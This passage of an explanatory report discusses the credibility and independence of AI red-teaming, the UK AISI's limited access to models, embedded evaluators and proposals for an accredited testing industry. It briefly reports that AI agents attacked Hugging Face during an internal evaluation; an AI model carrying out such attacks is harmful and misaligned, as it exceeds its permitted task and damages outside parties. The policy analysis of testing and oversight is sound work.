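Critics raised the problem of credibility before these incidents. In a 2024 survey subtitled "Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", Feffer, Sinha and three colleagues accepted that companies might use red-teaming effectively in private. But they argued that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre, a show of protection that provides little of it. Outsiders who can't see how a company tested its model have no good way to judge whether the testing was effective.

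Government testers depend less on a developer's money, but they still need its cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and would need legislation to get it. AISI lost access to new models for 17 days because of the White House's request in September. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee, in a letter that Kelly quotes, that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI later began testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, again under voluntary agreements.

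The British government has since promised further protections against AI threats. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objects that the plans contain no new regulatory powers, timetable or obligations on developers. Even the duty to report incidents might apply only to operators of essential services that are attacked, not to the company whose model carried out the attack.

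Developers have practical reasons for doing much of the testing themselves. Their own staff can test a model during training, while it is still easy to change, and don't need a secure arrangement for visitors. Developers can also cite Irregular's mistake as a reason for caution with outsiders, but the Hugging Face attack weakens that argument because it came from a test that OpenAI ran itself.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to be embedded in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Embedded evaluators could follow a model through its development instead of receiving it days before release, which would relieve much of the time pressure on testing. Their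 independence would depend on who pays them, who can dismiss them and whether they may publish without the company's approval. Two months after the pledges, Business Standard found that much of the testing remained within the companies.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest building up an independent testing industry. AISI would help set the requirements for testing models used in critical infrastructure, and the UK's national accreditation body could certify the firms that met them. Government contracts would give those firms income that didn't come from AI developers. Certification would show that a firm is competent, but the firm would still need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

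In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), AISI sets out what it considers most urgent. It believes that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and stresses that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. A test just before release comes too late for those risks, even if the testers are fully independent. For instance, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation, and one of the models behind them had not been released. AISI is not asking for its recommendations to become binding, so each developer can decide whether to adopt them.
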